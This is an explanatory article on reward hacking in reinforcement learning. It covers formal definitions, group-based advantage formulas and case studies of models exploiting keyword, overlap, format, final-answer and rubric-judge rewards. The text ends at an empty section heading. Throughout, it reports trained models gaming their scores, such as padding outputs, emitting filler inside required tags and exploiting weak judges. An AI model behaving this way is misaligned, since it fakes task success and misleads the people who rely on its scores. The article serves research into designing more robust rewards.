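# Reward hacking of simple scoring rules, and how the design of a reward changes what gets exploited

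## Scores that stand in for a goal, and how training follows them

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning where a program tries out behaviours, receives a number for each, and shifts towards those that score higher. A program hacks its reward when it raises that number without serving its designers' purpose. The problem is older than language models, but it matters for them now because developers train them against simple automatic scores, such as whether code passes its tests, a final answer matches the stored one, or a required word appears.

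OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, in which the company trained an agent (a program that acts in an environment) to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. A boat that follows the route hits targets as it goes, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course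 normally.

DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is optimal, and here they did. The training worked in the sense that the agent became very good at earning points.

The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone can measure it. In CoastRunners, it was winning the race. The *proxy score* is the measurable quantity that training rewards instead, which in CoastRunners was the points. The *checker* is the program or model that reads an output and assigns the proxy score. In CoastRunners it was the game's own scoring code, and it is often called a verifier in papers on language models. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs,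 and training changes that distribution. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a task. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy score through behaviour that does not serve the intended task.

That definition covers loosely constrained environments as well as badly chosen scores. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, where the scoring logic may be reasonable but a bug or omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. The first problem generally calls for changing what earns reward, and the second for repairing the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward signal and the environment together define the task.

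The general idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes Goodhart's original remark that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The version most people know as Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The original wording arguably fits the boat better, because high scores and finished races presumably went together among human players, and that regularity failed once training optimized the score alone.

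Lambert also distinguishes over-optimising a proxy from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A model that has over-optimised a proxy improves on the measure, and may do so on new examples too, so testing it on new tasks with the same checker will not reveal the problem.

### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, meaning how well it does the intended task, and let J₂(π) be its average proxy score. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

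J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house. Suppose a clean attic is really worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the proxy score counts only the number of clean rooms. Three policies are enough to show how the definition works.

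| Policy | Proxy score (J₂) | True reward (J₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen only | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 5.5 |

A robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom doubles its proxy score but lowers its true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Cleaning the whole house scores highest on both measures, so a robot that fully maximised the proxy would still do exactly what its owner wants. Even so, the proxy counts as hackable under this strict definition because it and the true reward rank one pair of policies in opposite orders, however good the final result and however unlikely training is to stop at the bad policy.

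If the kitchen is worth 2 instead of 3, the conflict disappears for a robot that always does the same thing, but it returns if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, and does so nine times out of ten, has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8. One that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so it has the higher proxy score but the lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in finite environments, two rewards that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they put every policy in the same order. A language model samples its outputs, so it is a stochastic policy, and no word count or string match will rank all its possible behaviours exactly by their real worth.

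This should worry a designer less than it first appears. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. Part of the problem is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training on the proxy may never come near. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

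*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this definition, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy had. This definition is more useful in practice because it depends on what training actually did. However, it misses a common case in which a model gets somewhat better at its task while also padding its answers with a rewarded word. The model's true reward ends up above the reference policy's, so this doesn't count as hacking, even though part of the model's score is unearned.

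### How training follows a score

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains models against programmatic checkers such as unit tests. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that programmatic checkers are narrow, although people often assume they are robust against hacking because they are objective. For example, a check on the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

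Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out the standard arrangement for code. The policy receives a problem x and samples a program y, and the checker runs y on the problem's tests. Under a *binary reward* the program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy produces a *group* of N rollouts for the same problem. Li and colleagues used 16.
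2. The checker assigns each rollout a score r.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean score from each r. The result, sometimes rescaled, is the rollout's *advantage*, A.
4. The training code adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

The adjustment in step 4 is the *policy gradient*. For one rollout, the change in the parameters θ is proportional to

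A · ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. Lambert derives it in full, but the idea fits in a few lines. The average score on a problem is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its score. The gradient of a probability π equals π · ∇ log π. So the gradient of the average score is itself an average, of score times ∇ log π, and the training code can estimate it from sampled rollouts without knowing anything about how the checker works. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout in question leaves this average unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. It does make the estimate less noisy.

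The checker influences training only through the scores it returns. Common group-based methods apply one advantage to the whole output, so if a high-scoring rollout contains sound reasoning, padding and a lucky keyword, training reinforces all three equally. Over many groups, the updates for features unrelated to the score tend to cancel out, because those features appear in low-scoring rollouts as well as high-scoring ones. Training continues to reinforce features that raise the score, even if the designer didn't want them.

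Training can directly reinforce only the outputs that the policy samples. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model starts reinforcement learning with most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the exploits that appear early in training should depend a good deal on the starting model.

Two formulas for the advantage recur in this literature. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

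Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The leave-one-out method (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from earlier work by Kool and colleagues and applied to language models, compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other N − 1 scores) / (N − 1).

Leaving out the rollout's own score keeps the baseline independent of it. The RLOO advantage equals N/(N − 1) times the difference between the rollout's score and the full group mean.

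If only the first of four programs in a group passes all the tests, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for the first program and 0.0625 for each of the others. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Ignoring ε, the advantage is about 1.73 for the first program and about −0.58 for each of the others.

| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
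|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Both methods make the first program more likely and the other three less likely, and in both the four advantages add up to zero. If the first program returned stored answers for the test inputs instead of solving the problem, every number in the table would stay the same.

If all four programs fail, or all four pass, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes no gradient under either formula. With a binary reward, this happens often on problems that are far too hard or far too easy for the model. But suppose the checker also adds 0.1 for an irrelevant word, and all four programs fail but one contains the word. The scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the group's only gradient now makes the word more likely. Under RLOO, this gradient is a tenth as strong as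 in the table. Under GRPO, it is practically as strong as in the table, because the division removes the scale of the scores. The division also gives extra weight to tasks that nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass.

Working systems usually add restraints on how far training can move the policy. Clipping limits the change from each batch of rollouts, and a penalty on divergence from a reference model keeps the policy near its starting point. Lambert reports that many reasoning models are now trained without that penalty. Neither restraint depends on whether the policy earned its score by doing the intended task or by exploiting the scoring rule.

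### Two accounts of why hacking happens

The more familiar account treats reward hacking as a specification problem, in which training exploits errors in the score. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the policy that maximises the true reward. By this test, the proxy in the boat race was misspecified and the one in the three-policy table above is not. They describe the usual remedy as repeated trial and error, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. This process is slow, but they argue that a proxy that produces very bad behaviour may need correcting in only a few places.

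Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post from a company that hosts reinforcement-learning runs, describes reward hacking as "a dynamics problem", a view it calls complementary. The claim rests on small runs with a deliberately planted keyword. On this account, a gap between score and task leads to reward hacking only if the exploit has nonzero probability under the starting policy, it varies across rollouts so that it produces an advantage, and the gradient from the intended task does not drown it out. That gradient does not protect the model when the task is already mastered or out of reach, as in the group of four failed programs.

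Both accounts accept that some gap between score and task has to exist. They differ over what determines *exploitability*, meaning how easily, how soon and to what extent training finds behaviour that raises the proxy score without improving performance on the task. If specification determines it, changing the checker should change the hacking, and changing the difficulty of the tasks under the same checker should matter much less. If dynamics matter, the same checker should give different results depending on the starting model and the difficulty of the tasks. The two accounts can also lead to conflicting practical advice. On the specification account, a stricter check closes a loophole. On the dynamics account, it may also make the legitimate part of the score too hard for the model to earn, so that any remaining loophole becomes the easiest thing to learn.

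## How trained models exploit keyword, overlap and format rules

The simplest checkers test surface features of a text by looking for a word, counting something, comparing strings or matching a pattern. This makes them fast and repeatable, but it also means that every such rule can be exploited by an output that earns a high score while doing as little of the intended task as possible.

| What the rule computes | Example | Cheapest output |
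|---|---|---|
| Presence of a word | The response includes two given keywords | The two keywords and nothing else |
| Overlap with a reference | Share of the reference's words that appear in the answer | A long list of likely words |
| Count or length | Exactly five numbers, or 20 characters | Any five numbers, or any 20 characters |
| Required format | Reasoning and answer inside separate tags | Tags around filler |
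| Match of a final answer | The last number equals the stored one | A lucky guess |

Most training runs combine several of these rules, and training reinforces a low-effort, high-scoring output only if the policy sometimes produces something like it. A model therefore won't necessarily learn the exploits listed in the table.

### Keywords, counts and lengths

Prime Intellect's planted keyword, "silver", isolates the presence rule. In ordinary training, presence and count rules mostly teach models to follow instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) lists typical constraints, such as including certain keywords, using a word N times, avoiding other words and finishing with an exact phrase. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) turned constraints like these into a reward. It added up to six constraints to each ordinary request, avoiding contradictory combinations,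 and trained models to satisfy them. By its own measure, the trained models outscored most of the leading models of the time, and training on several constraints at once helped with unfamiliar ones.

But nothing in such a reward depends on whether the response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, put the omission in a formula. For a request x, constraints c and response y, Bayes' rule gives

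log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + constant.

The checker is a proxy for the first term on the right, which concerns whether the response meets the constraints. It does not measure the second term, which concerns whether the response is a likely answer to the request.

In one experiment, five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on about 95,000 prompts and rewarded for the share of constraints they satisfied. Their average constraint satisfaction on the IFBench benchmark rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. But the quality of their answers, graded from 1 to 10 by a stronger model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in all five configurations.

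When a request required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the released model DeepSeek V4 Pro returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Graders rated this response 2.00, against 9.33 for the explanation the model wrote without the requirement. Nobody outside the company can say whether the model learned this from a reward for matching counts. The open OLMo 3 models are better evidence because their developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three matched pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers, although that training mixed constraints with other tasks.

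Some loss of quality may be an unavoidable result of obeying an awkward constraint. Yoon and colleagues partly address this possibility by also training the models with a revised reward. It adds a small bonus when the response's likelihood, given the request alone, falls between two limits. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's response to the request with its constraints, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its response without them. Above the upper limit the whole reward drops to zero, because rewarding likelihood directly had produced a new exploit, in which the models repeated phrases.

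Under the revised reward, constraint satisfaction rose only to 34.64, but quality held at 4.59. On prompts that the original model failed and the trained model passed, quality dropped by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under the plain reward. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained with the revised reward passed fewer prompts, which may have been the easier ones.

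Training does not always find a way to exploit length rules, even though they look even easier to exploit. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to teach a small Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance between the output's length and 20, so any 20 characters would have earned the maximum of zero. Instead, the model filled its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. All eight rollouts in each group then had the same score, so learning stopped less than 1% of the way through the data. Despite the post's title, this is not reward hacking in the sense used here, because the score ended up very low (an output of 256 characters scores −236).

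A count rule can also go unexploited when nearly every rollout satisfies it anyway, because the bonus then gives training little to reinforce. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automated search to find reward functions for school mathematics. One of the best gave 3 points for at least three lines of thinking, right or wrong, so padding to three lines would have been enough. On 1,319 test problems, the trained policy wrote an average of 6.13 lines. The model was plainly not stopping at the minimum, though the count doesn't prove that the lines were useful.

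### Overlap with a reference

Overlap rules compare an output with a text that people already accept as good. The best known is BLEU, for translation. Researchers first built these rules to evaluate translations, summaries and captions, and from about 2015 also used them as rewards. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained a captioning model directly on CIDEr, a metric based on the short word sequences that a caption shares with human captions of the same image. This raised the best CIDEr score on a public evaluation server from 104.9 to 114.7.

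Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained a model by the same method and found that 46.44 percent of its captions ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, while the model's average was 101.8. When they trimmed the fragments, the average fell to 96.1. This is very strong evidence of reward hacking, because the fragments are useless to a reader, yet removing them lowers the score.

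*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) found the same broken endings ("a woman is talking to a") and mostly removed them with a small change to the metric. It added an end-of-sentence marker to each reference caption, as earlier work had suggested, so that ending a sentence properly could count as a match. Guo and colleagues left the metric alone and restricted which words the model could sample. The restriction lowered their main captioning model's untrimmed score from 105.7 to 102.0, but human volunteers preferred the new captions 400 times and the old ones 251 times, with 349 ties.

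Language-model training more often uses overlap between sets of words. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines *recall* as the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and *precision* as the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. *Exact match* is 1 if the answer and the reference are identical apart from capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise.

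Suppose the question is why a ferry service stopped, and the reference answer is "engine fire damaged the ferry". The word list in the second row below is "engine fire storm strike fog ice flood crash damaged delayed sank the a ferry crew port".

| Answer | Words shared with the reference | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A fire in the engine room" (correct) | 3 of 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
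| The word list | 5 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| "A storm damaged the ferry" (wrong) | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Engine fire or storm damaged the ferry" (hedged) | 5 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The word list scores higher than the honest answer on recall but lower on precision and F1, which is the usual reason for preferring F1. But F1 also ranks a wrong answer above the correct one, because the wrong answer shares more phrasing with the reference, and it ranks the hedge above both. If these four answers formed a group, their mean F1 would be 0.61, so the honest answer would have a negative advantage and training would make it less likely. Exact match gives the list and the hedge a score of zero, but it does the same to the honest answer.

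#### When synonyms are free

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, with no fixed list of words to choose from. A fair metric for this task should not penalize "joyful" when the label is "happy", so their metric reduces each word to its base form, replaces synonyms with a single word, and assigns the result to a broad category on an emotion wheel. An emotion wheel is a chart that groups specific emotions under general ones. The metric then computes F1 over the categories and averages the results from five wheels.

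Merging emotion words into categories removes the precision penalty for redundant words. If a model lists six emotions that fall into two categories, precision counts two predictions, not six. Each extra word is another chance of a match. After training, the model wrote long lists of redundant emotion words.

Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the score by a length penalty, which equals 1 until the list has more words than the label and then falls. When the label has three emotions and the model predicts six, the strictest of the three versions they tried multiplies the score by 1/(6 − 3 + 1) = 0.25, the middle one by 3/6 = 0.5, and the mildest by log 3/log 6, or about 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest also caused what they call reward degradation, so they preferred the other two.

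The exploit added very little to the test score. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty and 68.05 with the mildest penalty, while a comparable model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84. Most of the improvement over that model remained once the lists were short. However, the test used the same family of metric as the training, so these results can't rule out other ways of exploiting that metric.

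#### More critiques, then the same critique again

Overlap rules can also compare arguments. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. Another language model compared each critique with one written by a human, and their similarity determined part of the reward.

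The similarity reward at first used recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell, as the word list in the ferry example would suggest. Replacing recall with F1 worked for longer, but late in extended runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. The similarity reward then rose unreasonably while the reward for choosing the right response declined.

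Repetition can raise a critique's F1 score if the matching model counts each copy as a separate point. A critique with one valid point and one invalid point has a precision of 0.5. If it makes the valid point three times, its precision rises to 0.75 while its recall stays the same. Wang and colleagues don't spell out this mechanism, but their fix is consistent with it. They instructed the matching model to check first whether the critique repeats itself.

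They had tested the candidate rules beforehand on 49 hand-labeled critiques. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the matching model, recall against all of the human's points agreed with the labels 94 percent of the time, the best result of any method, compared with 86 percent for the corresponding F1 rule. The sample is small, but a rule's accuracy on existing outputs seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy on outputs that training has shaped to exploit it.

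#### Short factual answers

The evidence is more confusing for search agents, models that query a search engine before answering a factual question. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that an exact-match reward led to very long answers, written to raise the chance of including the right one, and replaced it with F1. Under the usual definition of exact match, a single extra word brings the score to zero, so long answers could not have helped. Presumably the checker accepted any answer that contained the reference. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared a containment rule of that kind with exact match and F1, and got its best results from F1.

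Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 0.496 when they trained it on exact match, but only 0.471 when they trained it on F1. The F1 runs produced somewhat longer answers and then collapsed because the model increasingly stopped answering. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Missing and wrong answers both scored zero, so nothing discouraged the model from leaving questions unanswered. When they deducted 0.1 for failing to search and 0.1 for failing to answer, the average F1 rose to 0.525, higher than with either simple reward.

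These studies used different training set-ups, so it is hard to tell from them whether exact match or F1 is better. But Xu and colleagues' result suggests that the reward a rule gives for doing nothing can matter as much as how the rule compares answers.

### Required formats

Format rules exist partly so that a program can find the final answer and compare it with the stored one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning inside designated tags. The model's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models get hacked in large-scale training. Many later projects copied the design.

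Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, used it to train a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Their list of what happened under early versions of the format rule is unusually specific:

- The model skipped the thinking section, or put its reasoning in the answer section.
- It guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning.
- It went back to thinking after it had already given an answer.
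- It filled the thinking section by restating the question, or with phrases such as "thinking process here".

The last one matches the lowest-effort output from the table almost word for word, and the phrase closely resembles the placeholder in the training prompt.

Xie and colleagues gradually tightened the rule until each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order. They also required genuine reasoning, which pattern matching alone can't verify. A correct format earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5 and a missing one lost 2. They call the result "nearly unhackable", which is a strong claim for a string rule, but the model did learn to solve the puzzles. Its average accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.89, and it solved 67 percent of puzzles with eight characters after training on puzzles with three to seven.

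Rewarding format alone can make a model less accurate. In a small open testbed, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, was given such a reward on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step work with the final answer inside tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. Over 100 training steps, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the change happened by step 20, when compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060.

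In the reverse experiment on the same testbed, rewarding any output that contained the correct number reduced format compliance from 0.390 to 0.062. A reward that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3 improved both, raising compliance to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. These results come from one tiny model and one random seed, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. However, the collapse in accuracy is too large and steady to look like noise, and it happened without anyone planting an exploit.

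Even in a mixed reward, credit for format can make progress look better than it is. In one run reported by *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), F1 plus a format reward gave the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exactly correct answers, 20.5 percent. Exact match alone gave a peak reward of 0.216 and a peak rate of 21.6 percent. The difference in accuracy is negligible, and the higher reward came largely from the mixed rule giving at least 0.1 to any well-formed answer, even a wrong one.

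### Matching the final answer

A final-answer check is harder to satisfy without doing the task, but it ignores the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that under such a reward, guessing an answer and then verifying it always beats giving up. It offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts on science problems, not as the result of a training experiment. Models can exploit rule-induction tasks in a similar way, by listing the given examples instead of stating the rule behind them.

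Models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning more often when the answer is easy to guess. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. They also tested models on choosing the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with a flawed critique in 26 percent of cases, and one 7-billion-parameter model did so in 44 percent.

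In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained models to decide whether content violated a policy, and rewarded them only for matching the correct label. Over training, the models' explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and many ended up as little more than "true" or "false".

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the label is debatable because the reward did not favour brevity. The captioning case suggests testing whether undoing the behaviour lowers the score. Trimming the caption fragments did lower it, whereas lengthening the explanations did not make the labels worse. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for explanations of a target length, F1 on the labels stayed at 0.49 for one model and rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for another, with wide margins of error. On this evidence,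 the model mostly dropped a quality that the reward did not encourage.

This could be called hacking because the model may have skipped work that hard cases need. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning raised F1 to 0.61 and 0.60, so training with the label-only reward had missed some achievable accuracy. But a policy that misses available points is under-optimised, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting a score. The designers still lost something they wanted, and the distinction may matter to them only when they decide whether to correct an exploited rule or add a separate reward for a neglected quality.

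The shrinking explanations did distort a different measure, the rate of factual errors. This rate appeared to fall during training, but Liu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the explanations containing fewer statements that could be wrong. If the reward had included this rate, writing less would have been a true exploit.

### Correct answers that the rule rejects

String rules also reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics on model answers that GPT-4o had labelled as right or wrong. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14 percent of the correct answers, typically because the form was unexpected. A rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or the angle 0.5π with 90°.

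The problem was worse for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. The checkers recognised only 78 percent of correct answers on one difficult dataset, and one of them recognised 47 percent on a set of general science questions.

False rejections during training push the model towards the notation the checker accepts. If four rollouts are all correct and the checker accepts only one, the other three get negative advantages. The score then rises without any improvement in mathematics. When the small testbed rewarded only correct answers inside the tags, measured accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, largely because format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Among answers with the right format, the share that were correct rose from about 24 percent to about 30 percent.

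Learning the accepted notation is not necessarily hacking, since a designer may want answers in a standard form. But a rising score alone can't show whether a model has learned the subject or the format. Looser matching recognizes correct answers in more formats, but it can also accept wrong answers. In the testbed, a rule that accepted the correct number anywhere in the output caught 96 percent of the correct answers, but 30 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

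Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules had rejected. This raised average accuracy after training from 55.0 to 57.3 percent across six mathematics benchmarks, although some of the other model judges they tried could also be exploited.

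## Replacing string rules with rubrics and model judges

The usual remedy for keyword rules is to have a language model, called a *judge*, assign the whole score rather than only recheck the answers a rule rejects. The judge marks each answer against a list of written criteria called a *rubric*. Rubrics also allow reinforcement learning on tasks that have no stored answer to match, such as giving medical advice.

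### From criteria to a single score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a recipe on which later studies build:

1. A strong language model reads the request and a trusted reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can check one at a time.
2. It labels each criterion by importance, and each label has a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid.
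3. The policy samples 16 answers to the request.
4. The judge decides, for every answer and every criterion, whether the answer meets it.
5. The training code adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
6. GRPO turns the 16 scores into advantages, as it would with any other checker.

Suppose the request is "How should I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" and the rubric has four criteria.

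| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says to take it with food and explains that it can irritate the stomach | Essential | 1.0 |
| Names a group of people who should avoid it | Important | 0.7 |
| Suggests something besides medicine, such as rest | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not recommend more than the dose on the packet | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The answer "Take it with food, because it can irritate the stomach, and rest the knee" meets every criterion except the second. It scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or about 0.76. It earns almost a third of the available marks by not mentioning a dose.

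The quality of the criteria matters a good deal. *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of machine-written rubrics, says that criteria written from the request alone tend to become generic or invented, so it also draws on sample responses. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 percent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score was 32.0 percent when the rubrics were written without the reference, and 23.9 percent when a judge gave one overall mark without a rubric or a reference answer.

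Their main result was a relative gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench over that single-mark judge. In the variant that achieved this, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark instead of adding up separate verdicts. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the benchmark answers, so this comparison could not show whether the policy had improved in general or had adapted to that judge.

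### Gains that did not transfer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each domain they trained the model twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that costs much more to run.

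A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel never influenced training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
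|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score: start, best, final | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the newly credited criteria were ones the whole panel considered unmet. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

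Part of the climb may be an artifact of the measure. Once a policy stops improving, fewer of its new credits are earned, so even a constant rate of judging errors would make up a growing share of them. The HealthBench scores aren't affected by this. Under the weak judge they peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of the gain, while under the strong judge they held. Training with the weak judge still improved the medical answers overall. The panel's score for them rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 and was still 0.360 at step 450.

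The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The strong judge scored about 80, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The weak judge was only four to six points behind on this fixed set of answers, but training with it produced about seven times as many wrongly credited criteria.

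Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with newer Qwen3 policies. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the stronger judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent.

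The training judge's score didn't indicate when to stop training, because it was highest at or next to the final checkpoint in all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. They found a better signal in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrank as the panel's score rose and stopped shrinking when the score stalled, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in each run.

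### Half-met criteria

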